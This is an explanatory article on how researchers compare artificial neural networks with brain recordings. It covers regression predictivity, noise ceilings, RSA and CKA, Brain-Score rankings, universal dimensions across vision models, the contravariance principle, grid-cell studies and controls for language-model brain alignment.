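Centaur may be useful to psychology even if its mechanism is nothing like ours. Binz and colleagues used it to improve a theory of how people choose between two products that four experts have rated. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, had suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This theory explained the choices better than earlier theories, but not as well as Centaur.

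The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the new theory did not. In these cases people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, the theory fitted the data as well as Centaur did. They had used Centaur to find which choices were predictable, but the explanation of those choices is the small theory, whose steps anyone can read and test.

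## How is a network's activity compared with a brain area's?

Matching behaviour does not show how each system gets from input to response, so researchers also compare the activity inside them. They show the same images to a network and to a person or a monkey, record activity in both, and calculate how well the recordings match. Several measures of this match are in common use, and each ignores some differences between the systems, so the same pair can score perfectly on one and poorly on another.

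### What the recordings measure

Recording from a network is easy because a researcher only has to run each image through it and save the activity of every unit in some layer. In xcorr's *How can a neural network be like the brain?*, Patrick Mineault arranges the results in a table, X, with one row per image and one column per unit. The brain recordings go into a second table, Y, with the same rows but different columns.

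In people, the recordings usually come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen near active brain tissue. According to Guest and Love's *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, this signal starts about two seconds after the neural activity, peaks at five or six seconds and returns to baseline at around ten, whereas neurons act within milliseconds.

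The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and each column of Y holds the responses of one voxel. A voxel contains about a million neurons, and its signal is roughly the sum of their activity. As Guest and Love put it, 3 + 5 and 6 + 2 both equal 8, so fMRI can't distinguish two firing patterns with the same total. In the visual cortex, for example, cells that prefer edges of the same orientation cluster in columns about half a millimetre wide, according to *A comparison of fMRI adaptation and multivariate pattern classification analysis*. A typical voxel is three millimetres across, so it covers dozens of columns.

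Stronger scanners allow smaller voxels. *BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026), a set of tools for comparing models with brains, includes the Natural Scenes Dataset, whose voxels are 1.8 millimetres across. Each has a volume of 5.8 cubic millimetres, compared with 27 for a voxel 3 millimetres across. If the larger voxel contains a million neurons, the smaller one still contains about 200,000.

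Blood oxygen is also an indirect measure of firing. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) reports experiments that recorded electrical activity and fMRI together in monkeys. The fMRI signal reflected the input to an area and the processing within it more than the area's output. In some cases the blood response remained just as strong after the neurons had stopped firing. Still, fMRI patterns for a cat resemble those for a dog more than those for a truck, so some of the brain's distinctions survive the pooling.

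Electrodes are much more precise, but researchers mostly use them in animals. An electrode can pick up the firing of a single neuron next to its tip, or the combined firing of a small group within 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres. A study may record from only a few hundred sites, though, in areas that contain millions of neurons.

### Fitting and testing a prediction

Suppose a person in a scanner has seen 1,000 photographs several times each, and we want to know how well one layer of a network predicts the activity in one voxel of the person's brain.

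1. Average the voxel's responses to each photograph over the repeats.
2. Run the same photographs through the network and record the layer's activity.
3. Set aside 200 of the photographs.
4. Using the other 800, find a weight for each unit so that the weighted sum of the units' activities comes as close as possible to the voxel's responses.
5. Keep those weights fixed, predict the voxel's responses to the 200 photographs, and correlate the predictions with the recorded responses.
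6. Repeat with a different 200 set aside each time, and then for every voxel in the brain area. The median correlation is the area's score.

This score measures neural predictivity, meaning how well the network's activity predicts brain activity on images that played no part in fitting the weights.

A common method for the fourth step is ridge regression. If **y** is the list of the voxel's responses and **w** the list of weights, both for activities measured from their averages, ridge regression chooses the **w** that minimises

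‖**y** − X**w**‖² + λ‖**w**‖²

The first term is the sum of the squared prediction errors. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher sets, usually by trying several values on part of the fitting data. The second term discourages large weights, which often fit chance features of the particular images. When λ is zero, this is ordinary regression.

In *Brain-Score* (2018), Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues applied a similar procedure to electrode recordings from two macaque monkeys. The monkeys saw 2,560 images, each about 50 times for a tenth of a second. The electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, and 168 in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later stage important for recognising objects. The researchers used partial least squares instead of ridge regression. This method first condenses the layer's activity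 into a few combinations of units that vary with the neural response. In this study there were 25.

The images showed 64 objects, such as particular faces and chairs, pasted onto unrelated backgrounds in varying positions, sizes and poses. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, fitted the weights on 90 percent of the images and tested them on the rest, with the same mix of objects in both parts. The main test therefore covered only new views of the same 64 objects. They also ran a harder test with recordings from different neurons and photographs very unlike the original images.

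Each fitted prediction is a weighted sum of the activity of many units, commonly described as a "synthetic neuron". In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, Grujičić and Illari question whether the network uses the information in this sum to recognise objects. The regression is fitted only to track the real neuron, so the network may never use the resulting combination of units.

### The noise ceiling

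Even a perfect model could not predict the recordings exactly, because a neuron or voxel responds a little differently each time the same image appears. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given how reliable the recordings are.

To estimate how well a perfect model's predictions would correlate with the recordings, researchers split the repeated recordings for each image into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across images. If this correlation is *h*, the reliability of the average over all repeats is 2*h* / (1 + *h*). A perfect model's predictions would correlate with that average at the square root of its reliability.

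Suppose the two halves correlate at 0.22. The reliability is 0.44 / 1.22, or 0.36, and the ceiling is its square root, 0.60. If a network's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.42, researchers divide 0.42 by 0.60 and report a score of 0.70.

In our example, the score of 0.70 means that the network explains about half of the variation that any model could explain, not 70 percent, because the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation. The network's predictions account for about 18 percent of the variation in the recordings, and a perfect model's would account for 36 percent. Some researchers report the squared score, which here would be 0.49. On Brain-Score's software page, an example with a raw correlation of 0.225 and a ceiling of 0.816 has a score of 0.076, which is the square of their ratio.

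When the recordings come from several people, agreement between them can also provide a ceiling. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) calculate a lower bound on it by correlating each person's data with the average of everyone else's, and an upper bound by including that person in the average. If the best model reaches a ceiling far below 1, they say the next step is to get better data, because noise may be hiding faults in the model.

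### Comparing whole patterns

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares which images produce similar responses in a network and in a brain area. It needs no fitted weights. If a layer responds almost identically to a robin and a sparrow but differently to a truck, researchers check whether the brain area does the same.

For images *i* and *j*, let **x**ᵢ and **x**ⱼ be the patterns of activity across all the units in the layer. One common measure of their dissimilarity is

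*d*ᵢⱼ = 1 − correlation(**x**ᵢ, **x**ⱼ)

Another measure of dissimilarity is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the patterns. A researcher calculates the dissimilarity of every pair of images in the network, which gives 4,950 numbers for 100 images, and does the same for the brain area. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists. Nili and colleagues recommend correlating ranks instead of the numbers, because there is little reason to expect distances in a model to be linearly related to distances in fMRI data.

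Because the lists refer only to pairs of images, researchers don't have to decide which unit corresponds to which voxel, but RSA doesn't show which units or voxels produce the distances. With straight-line distances and ranks, the result also stays the same if the whole set of patterns is rotated, reflected, scaled equally, or changed in any other way that leaves the distances in the same order. Correlation distance also ignores the overall level and strength of each pattern. Grujičić and Illari complain that researchers seldom give a theoretical reason for their choice of distance, even though different choices can lead to different judgments of similarity.

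The other widely used measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its usual, linear form, it starts by subtracting each unit's average activity, and each voxel's, so that every column is centred on zero. Next, it takes one unit and one voxel, multiplies their activities image by image, adds up the products and squares the total. Doing this for every combination of a unit and a voxel and adding the results gives a number S(X, Y). Then

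CKA = S(X, Y) / √(S(X, X) × S(Y, Y))

where S(X, X) and S(Y, Y) come from comparing each system with itself in the same way. In matrix notation this is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements of patterns are identical apart from rotation, reflection and overall size, which it ignores.

CKA and RSA are more alike than they look. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that comparing every unit with every voxel gives the same result as comparing the two tables of similarities between images. The two measures usually lead to similar conclusions, though not always about particular areas. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), an fMRI study of how people see scenes, they correlated at 0.91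 across brain regions. But CKA gave higher scores than RSA to an area on the side of the brain involved in recognising objects, and lower scores to early visual areas.

### What ordinary regression cannot see

Take a network A with just two units, *a*₁ and *a*₂. The units of network B carry their sum and their difference: *b*₁ = *a*₁ + *a*₂ and *b*₂ = *a*₁ − *a*₂. A neuron in the brain responds at twice the activity of *a*₁. For four images, the activities might be:

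| Image | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Network A predicts the neuron perfectly, with a weight of 2 on *a*₁ and 0 on *a*₂. Network B also predicts it perfectly, with a weight of 1 on each unit, since *b*₁ + *b*₂ = 2*a*₁. Both networks get the highest possible score, although no unit of B matches a unit of A, and only A has a unit that behaves like the neuron. Any other mixture of *a*₁ and *a*₂ from which the originals can be recovered would get the same score.

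CKA and RSA with straight-line distances also fail to distinguish A from B. Taking the sum and the difference rotates and reflects the patterns and makes every distance √2 times as large, so both measures give 1. But they can detect unequal stretching. If network C has units *c*₁ = *a*₁ and *c*₂ = 10*a*₂, regression still predicts the neuron perfectly from C, but images 2 and 3, which are among the furthest apart in A, are the closest pair in C. For these four images, the CKA between A and C is 0.71 and the rank correlation of their distances is zero.

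Ridge regression falls in between. To predict a neuron that responds at 2*a*₂, network A needs a weight of 2 and network C a weight of 0.2, so the penalty is 100 times smaller for C. Ridge regression can therefore more easily use a feature that a network expresses strongly.

Researchers disagree about which of these differences should count. Kornblith and colleagues note that if we mix a layer's units in a reversible way and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the mixing, the network's output stays the same, which is a reason to ignore mixing. But they also found that networks trained from different random starting weights tend to express the same features strongly, and that the strength of features affects how networks learn. They conclude that a measure should ignore rotation and overall size but not unequal stretching.

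Centered kernel alignment (CKA) may be too lenient a measure of similarity. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) points out that if the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way, CKA between the original and shuffled images is still 1, although the shuffling destroys every visible shape. Mineault therefore distinguishes three kinds of correspondence. The strictest pairs single units with single neurons, the next allows rotations, and the loosest allows any linear mixture. Each is a mapping class, a set of transformations that researchers allow when they use one system's activity to predict another's, and a score has a clear meaning only when its mapping class is specified.

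### Prediction has a direction

The neuroscientist Alex Williams argues in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* (2026) that neuroscientists should not confuse a model's accuracy in predicting the brain with its similarity to the brain. A network may predict a brain area well even if the brain area can't predict the network, but RSA and CKA give the same score in both directions.

For example, with the four images above, network A explains all of the variation in the neuron, but the neuron explains only half of the variation in A, because it contains no information about *a*₂. The CKA between them is 0.71 in both directions. If A had a thousand more units unrelated to the neuron, its forward prediction could still be perfect, but the CKA would fall.

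A high regression score shows that the network contains the information needed to reconstruct the brain's responses. It doesn't show that the network organises that information in the same way, or that it contains nothing that the brain area lacks. Measuring in only one direction isn't always a fault. Mineault defends one-way scores, arguing that one system may really contain more than the other. Large language models, for example, handle more languages and file formats than most people do. But anyone who claims that a network works like a brain area needs to explain the extra content.

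Williams also prefers measures that are true distances, so that two systems can't both be close to a third yet far from each other. Such a measure lets researchers place many brains and networks on one map. More than 30 measures are in use, and he recommends reporting several, since no single number captures everything that matters.

### How a researcher's choices raise the score

Most networks have many more layers than the visual system has areas, so researchers usually try every layer and report the best match. Kubilius and colleagues did this for most of the networks they compared, but not for their own, CORnet-S, which has four parts assigned in advance to four visual areas. They still chose its best time point.

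Choosing the best layer makes the score too high on average. Suppose a network has 50 layers that all predict an area equally well, and chance errors in the measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the best of the 50 scores will be about 0.02 too high. The errors of neighbouring layers probably aren't independent, which would make the real effect smaller. It can still matter, because the differences between networks are small. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) found that the scores of networks of very different design often differ by only a few hundredths. Choosing the layer on one set of images and scoring it on another removes this bias.

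It does not solve the more basic problem that a network with many layers has more chances to contain a good match. The claim "some layer of this network resembles IT" is weaker than the claim that a particular layer plays the role of IT. Evidence for the second claim should at least show that the layers matching successive brain areas come in the same order as those areas.

Having many units also makes the fit more flexible. A layer can have 100,000 units, but the monkey experiment provided only 2,304 images for fitting the weights. With more units than images, ordinary regression can usually reproduce the recorded responses to those images exactly, even if the units' activity is random. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that when every layer being compared has at least as many independent units as there are images, any measure unaffected by all reversible linear mixing of the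 units gives every layer the same score.

Testing on new images guards against overfitting, because weights that fit only the accidents of the first images will predict responses to the new ones badly. But many sets of weights fit the first images equally well, and the regression method determines which one the researcher gets. Penalties and condensed features are ways of choosing among them, and the score partly reflects that choice. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf define a brain model as a network plus a learned mapping, and treat improving the mapping as one of three ways to raise the score, along with training the network more and fine-tuning on brain data.

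### Ranking networks with Brain-Score

Brain-Score is a public platform that ranks networks by scores like these. It began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT. In the 2018 version, a network's overall score was the average of its predictivity for V4, its predictivity for IT and a measure of how well its pattern of errors matched people's. DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101 scored highest. The platform now covers language as well as vision, with dozens of datasets, according to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score*.

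Schrimpf and colleagues designed the ranking to find out which networks have mechanisms like the brain's. They assumed that the networks "most functionally similar to the brain" will contain the most brain-like mechanisms. They concluded that no network had yet captured all the relevant mechanisms, because the networks left much of the variation in the recordings unexplained. But the assumption itself needs support, because networks A, B and C in the examples above would tie for first place in predicting the neuron.

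Before Brain-Score provided a common benchmark, laboratories mostly tested their own models on their own data, so it was hard to tell whether a new model was better. Schrimpf and colleagues (2020) argue that combining experiments from many laboratories also pushes researchers towards models that explain a whole domain, such as vision, instead of a single finding. Networks that were better at labelling photographs used to be better at predicting brain activity, but the 2018 Brain-Score results showed that this relationship had become weak among the most accurate networks. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that, across 135 networks, predictions of IT became worse as accuracy improved.

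A single ranking hides such details. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) examined 80 networks scored on 69 measures of similarity to humans or monkeys, most of them from Brain-Score. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198, so a network that did well on one often did poorly on another. The top two networks in the overall ranking were only 71st and 75th on the neural measures. They ranked so high because the overall score averaged a behavioural score and a neural score, and the behavioural scores were higher and varied more.

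Ahlert and colleagues then averaged each network's ranks across the measures instead of its scores. The new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.47, although the recordings, networks and individual scores were the same.

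## Why do networks of different design predict the same brain area about equally well?

Networks with little in common often get neural predictivity scores within a few hundredths of each other. If many designs predict a brain area equally well, we can't tell from a high score which of them resembles the brain. We may still learn something about the brain from it, depending on why the scores are so similar.

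### Different designs with similar scores

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine networks that other researchers had built and trained to sort the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet into 1,000 categories. The networks had between 8 and 201 layers, and between 1.24 million and 138 million parameters. All nine were convolutional, meaning that a unit in an early layer receives input from a small patch of the image, and the same weights apply to every patch.

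The brain data came from fMRI scans of 24 people looking at 62 pictures of faces, bodies, objects and places. Storrs and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) on all 1,891 pairs of pictures to compare each network with human inferior temporal cortex (IT). They did this for each network both with random weights and after training.

They also tested each network with and without fitting it to the brain data. To fit a network, they reduced each layer to 100 combinations of units, weighted these combinations to match the dissimilarities in the brain, and then weighted the layers. They scored the fitted network on pictures and people not used in the fitting.

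Trained networks explained 57 percent more of the explainable variation than untrained ones, and fitting improved the match by a further 124 percent. After training and fitting, all nine networks predicted the inferior temporal cortex (IT) equally well. They also predicted V1, the first visual area of the cortex, equally well, although V1 and IT represent the pictures very differently. The fits to V1 gave more weight to early layers.

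The study used only 62 pictures, so it could have missed small differences between networks, and all nine networks had the same general design. Conwell, Prince and colleagues compared how well 72 networks predicted fMRI responses in 16 regions of the human visual system in *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*. Some were transformers, which split an image into patches and calculate how much each patch should draw on every other. Others were MLP-Mixers, which combine the patches using fixed weights. Even these differences in design had very little effect on how well the networks predicted the responses.

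Networks predicted the brain clearly better if they had learned to categorise images or had learned by self-supervision, which uses no human labels. The group later extended the comparison to 224 networks in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (2024). Training images can matter too. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compares versions of two designs trained on different collections of images. For both designs, the ImageNet version predicted neurons best, although one of the other collections had 3.5 billion Instagram images. So scores are about equal mainly when networks differ in design rather than in training, and they are closest after researchers have fitted the networks to the brain.

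### Predicting visual cortex from captions

Even a model that has never processed an image can predict activity in visual cortex. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) used fMRI recordings of eight people looking at thousands of photographs that other people had captioned. The researchers gave the captions to MPNet, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. They then predicted each voxel's response to a photograph from the embedding of its caption.

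The predictions were accurate across much of the visual system, and their accuracy came close to the level of agreement between different people's responses. The fitted model also predicted the specialities of particular areas. For example, it predicted more activity in known face and body areas for a new sentence about a bearded man smiling at the camera than for one about a beautiful landscape.

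Embeddings of whole captions matched the brain better than embeddings of only the nouns or only the verbs, or an average of the embeddings of the separate words. Word order made little difference, since the embeddings of scrambled captions correlated at 0.91 with those of the originals.

This match shows that higher visual areas carry information about the kinds of things people mention in captions. It isn't evidence that visual cortex works like a language model, because a person had already done the visual work of looking at each photograph and picking out what was worth mentioning before MPNet received anything.

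Other results fit this reading. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's similarity judgments for images and for sentences both predicted fMRI responses in much the same visual areas, with correlations peaking at 0.363 for images and 0.353 for sentences. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues report that language models also predict visual responses in monkeys. Since monkeys have no human language, the match can't depend on language having shaped their visual cortex.

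The order of processing does distinguish vision models from language models. According to *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, early layers of vision models tend to match early visual areas, and later layers tend to match later areas. Language models given captions do not show this progression.

The similar scores have at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be right. Networks and brains may become alike because they process the same kinds of images, or because a hard task has few good solutions. In either case the likeness would be real, although it might be abstract. But the scores may also be similar because they depend mostly on a few strong features, or because models and brain recordings both reflect something incidental, such as the timing of words. In those cases much of the apparent likeness would come from how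 researchers measure it.

### What natural images have in common

In photographs of the world, neighbouring points usually have similar colours, edges tend to continue, and boats usually appear on water. A system that learns from enough photographs may pick up these regularities whatever its design. For example, humans, mice and many artificial networks all have units that respond to edges of a particular orientation.

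Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for such shared features in more than 200,000 dimensions of network activity. Each dimension was a principal component of a layer. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the units that varies most across images, the second is the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For each component, they calculated two numbers:

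- **Universality:** how well the activity of other networks predicts the component. This is the median correlation across those networks.
- **Brain similarity:** how well fMRI responses in visual cortex predict the component. This is the mean correlation across eight people.

The second measure works in the opposite direction to neural predictivity, so it can reveal content in the network that the brain recordings lack.

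Most components appeared in only one network, and the fMRI responses did not predict them. A few were both universal and similar to the brain. Hardly any were similar to the brain but missing from other networks, so a network's particular design or training task seems to add little to its match to the brain. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions, its RSA score changed little.

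They repeated the analysis on four sets of networks. The table gives the correlation between universality and brain similarity in each set, before and after they controlled for the components' rank, since high-ranking components vary most and tend to be more universal.

| Networks compared | Dimensions | Correlation | Controlling for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 copies of one design with different starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
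| 19 designs trained on one task | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| One design trained on nine tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained copies of one design | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Untrained networks also share some dimensions, because natural images produce regular patterns even in random filters. In these networks, brain similarity rises steadily with universality, and the correlation between the two is therefore high, but brain similarity never gets as high as it does in trained networks. So learning contributes something beyond the regularities of images.

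The finding about ten dimensions could mean that these dimensions are the core of what brains and networks share, or that the RSA score depends on so little of a network's activity that almost everything else could vary without changing the score. Controlling for rank weakens the correlations considerably but does not remove them, which suggests that both interpretations are partly right. Chen and Bonner also discarded information about where in the image a feature appeared, so their analysis could not detect differences in how networks and brains represent location.

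In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Hosseini and colleagues selected sentences and images on which networks agreed or disagreed, and found that the networks matched brain responses better on the items where they agreed.

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) compared 162 networks more strictly in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*. They took 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and measured how similarly each network responded to the two photographs in every pair. They summarised each network's similarities with 50 dimensions, one of which might have high values for animals and values near zero for tools. They then paired the dimensions of different networks one to one, without allowing weighted mixtures.

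The networks agreed only partly. The most universal dimension scored 0.54, where 1 means that every network has it, and repeated analyses of the same network agreed with each other at about 0.84. But the more universal dimensions were easier to interpret. People who looked at the images with the highest values could find no visual or conceptual theme in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal ones. About 80 percent of the most universal dimensions reflected the meaning of the objects, at least in part.

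Networks with more universal dimensions also predicted activity in monkey IT better, with a correlation of 0.74 across networks. In another test, people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. The more universal half of a network's dimensions predicted these choices slightly better than the other half did, at 42 percent compared with 37 percent, where guessing would give 33 percent.

Mahner and colleagues found that universality did not depend reliably on a network's design, size or accuracy. They conclude that no single feature of design or training explains it. Their evidence is convincing for design, since they compared 64 networks, but less so for the training task. In one comparison, they used 25 networks with the same design and training images, each trained on a different task. The networks that recognised objects or scenes had the largest number of universal dimensions, and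 those that did simpler image processing, such as removing noise, had the fewest. If the statistics of images alone produced the shared dimensions, the task should not have mattered. They also found a large difference between two families of self-supervised training. It was not statistically significant, but they compared only ten networks.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, think the agreement may come from a narrow choice of networks. People took the training photographs, decided what to put in the frame and named the categories. Engineers also based parts of the networks' design on the human visual system. An *Umwelt* is the world as a particular organism senses and uses it, so a bee's includes ultraviolet light but not red. Bosch and colleagues argue that current networks resemble human brains because they share much of the human *Umwelt*,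 not because every capable system converges on one representation of reality. They propose testing this with networks trained on very different data and for very different purposes. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are mostly suited to tasks that people find useful.

If all networks learned the same brain-like features, researchers couldn't use those features to choose between designs. They would still have learned that the features don't depend much on design, and could ask which images and tasks produce them. CCN's *Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations* (2025), the announcement of a conference debate, therefore goes too far in warning that comparing models would be "futile" in that case.

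Shared dimensions would be a real similarity, because the network and the brain would distinguish images in some of the same ways, but they would not make the two algorithmically equivalent. A convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole image, which Bosch and colleagues note a brain cannot do. A transformer combines information from different patches in yet another way. All three may distinguish animals from tools by different steps.

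### Hard tasks with few solutions

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience, part 2* (2024), the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed another reason for convergence. According to their contravariance principle, the harder a task is, the fewer mechanisms can perform it. Two systems that perform a hard task are therefore more likely to work alike than two systems that perform an easy one.

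A machine that multiplies numbers up to 12 can use either repeated addition or a stored table. But if it has to multiply any two ten-digit numbers, the table would need about 10^20 entries, and repeated addition could take billions of steps. A practical machine would have to use something more like long multiplication. Evolution provides similar cases, such as the eyes of octopuses and mammals.

But even if a hard task has few solutions, those solutions may differ. In the lobster simulations, most connection strengths still covered their full range among the circuits that passed the stricter test. A defender of the principle could reply that connection strengths are too fine a detail to compare, because all the surviving circuits had the same general organisation. In that case the principle supports similarity in organisation, but not in the details.

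Large networks also have room for many more features than a task requires. A network could contain the few features that every good solution needs alongside thousands that are unique to that network, which is roughly what Chen and Bonner found. The subtitle of *Contravariance Theory* (2026), "Strong Alignment for Minimal Solutions to Hard Tasks", limits the prediction to solutions without these extra features.

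Some evidence supports the principle, since the training task affects how well networks predict the brain, while the design hardly does. Doerig and colleagues also trained networks to produce the embedding of a photograph's caption from the photograph, which requires more information about a scene than naming one object does. These networks matched the brain better than many leading vision models trained on far more data.

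Other evidence is less favourable to the idea that harder tasks produce more brain-like networks. Networks that labelled photographs more accurately once matched the brain better, but this relationship has weakened or even reversed among the most accurate networks. Mahner and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and universality across 101 networks.

Defenders of the principle can reply that the visual system did not evolve to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so a network that gets better at this need not become more like a brain. This is reasonable, but it makes the principle harder to test. Anyone who uses the principle to predict a match has to say in advance what the brain's task is and how hard it is. Otherwise they can explain every failure by saying the task was too easy or the wrong one.

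### The case of grid cells

Research on grid cells shows what can go wrong. These neurons are in the entorhinal cortex, and each fires when an animal is at any of several regularly spaced places that form a triangular grid across the floor. Researchers think that grid cells help an animal with path integration, which means keeping track of its position by adding up its movements. Several groups trained networks on path integration and reported that some units developed similar grids. This suggested that the task itself explains why brains have grid cells.

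In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained many such networks with different settings. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90 percent of more than 11,000 networks learned the task, but only about 10 percent of those had any grid-like units.

Whether grids appeared depended mainly on the readout, the pattern of output that researchers train the network to produce for each position. Grids appeared when the researchers chose and tuned a particular kind of readout, which may not be biologically realistic. With other readouts, the networks usually still learned to track position but did not develop grids. The grid-like units that did appear lacked some important properties of real grid cells. The group repeated its conclusion the following year in *Disentangling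 Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*.

A defender of the contravariance principle could say that path integration is too easy. Most of the networks learned it, so we should expect many solutions. Perhaps the brain has to do something harder, such as tracking position accurately over long distances with unreliable neurons, and grid cells are one of the few ways to do that. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but it does show that training a network on a task the brain performs isn't enough to give the network the brain's mechanism.

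Whether researchers guided the training also affects how much we should learn from a match. A network that develops grids without any guidance is evidence that the task leads to grids. If researchers already know about grid cells and adjust the training until grids appear, a match is likely whether or not the task is the real cause, so it is very weak evidence that the task is.

### Strong features and weak ones

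A third explanation is that many common measures give more weight to features that cause large differences in activity, so the scores depend mostly on those features. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representation Biases* that the size of a feature's effect on activity can be a poor guide to its importance.

In one set of experiments, small networks received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to answer two unrelated questions. The easy question was whether one particular input was 1. The hard question was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The networks learned to answer both questions perfectly, even for new inputs. In the last layer before the answers, the answer to the easy question explained more than 50 percent of the variation in activity, while the answer to the hard question explained only about 5 percent.

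When the researchers compared networks using RSA, a network that had learned both an easy task and a hard one looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy task and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could even look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks.

For example, suppose a network has to detect whether a picture shows an animal and whether it shows an odd number of objects. One unit has an activity of 3 for animals and 0 otherwise, and the other has an activity of 1 for odd numbers and 0 otherwise. A second network has only the animal unit, and a third has only the number unit. The table shows the distance between the two pictures in each of six pairs, for each network.

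| Pair of pictures | Both units | Animal unit only | Number unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dog, two dogs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One cup, two cups | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One dog, one cup | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Two dogs, two cups | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| One dog, two cups | 3.16 | 3 | 1 |
| Two dogs, one cup | 3.16 | 3 | 1 |

The distances in the first network correlate at 0.998 with those in the animal-only network and at −0.44 with those in the number-only network. By this measure, the animal-only network matches the first almost perfectly, although it lacks half of what the first network's task requires.

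Regression scores can have a similar problem. Suppose 90 percent of the variation in a neuron's activity comes from easy features, and the rest comes from a hard feature that is just as important to the animal. A network that lacks the hard feature could still predict the neuron with a correlation of about 0.95, the square root of 0.9. If most networks learn the same easy features, they will get similar scores, however much their other features differ.

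According to Lampinen and colleagues, the imbalance has two main causes. One is that networks usually learn easy features first, and the features they learn early end up stronger. Training a network on the hard task first reduced the imbalance. The other cause is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature. For example, to detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can have one unit for "the first but not the second" and another for "the second but not the first". Or it can have a unit for "at least one" and subtract the activity of a unit for "both". Both methods give the same answers using units that respond differently. So the features that networks can compute in several ways may also be the ones that affect a similarity score least.

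Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The computer performs the intended calculation, but the pattern of its internal states looks nothing like the one for the same calculation on unencrypted data.

It is unclear how much of the agreement between networks and brains this explains. The researchers knew exactly which features their small networks needed, and nobody has such a list for visual cortex. The researchers also report similar biases in larger networks for images and language, but that doesn't show that brains have them. Chen and Bonner's control for rank suggests that the strength of features accounts for only part of the match. Mahner and colleagues found almost no relationship between how universal a dimension was and how much it contributed to a network's pattern of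 similarities.

A good overall score can also hide large differences. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* compares how consistently human brains and 14 convolutional networks represent an object when its appearance changes. In people, this consistency increases from lower to higher visual areas, but in the networks it decreases from lower to higher layers. A researcher who reports only the best-matching layer would miss this difference in how processing develops from one stage to the next.

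### Timing, word order and other incidental causes

Finally, a model may predict brain activity because both reflect something incidental. When a person listens to a story, changes in the speed of the speech affect both brain activity and any list of numbers that changes with each word. Brain recordings and the activity of a language model also tend to change slowly, and two slowly changing signals can easily correlate by chance.

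*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) tested whether language models predict brain recordings better than strict controls do. One control replaced the model's activity with random numbers that changed just as slowly. Another shifted the model's activity in time so that it lined up with the wrong words. Others shuffled the words or reversed the context. If the controls predict the recordings as well as the model does, the model's accuracy isn't evidence that it and the brain process language in the same way.

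To pass the full test, a model had to meet four main requirements:

1. It had to predict brain activity better than a simple baseline and better than the best control.
2. Its pattern of matches across recording sites had to resemble the brain's own pattern.
3. Removing one kind of information from the model, such as how surprising each word was, had to harm the corresponding predictions more than others.
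4. Its score had to come reasonably close to the reliability of the brain recordings.

No model passed. The model beat the baseline in 196 of the 414 comparisons for the first requirement, but the best control beat the model in all 196. Controls could account for the apparent match in all 146 final results.

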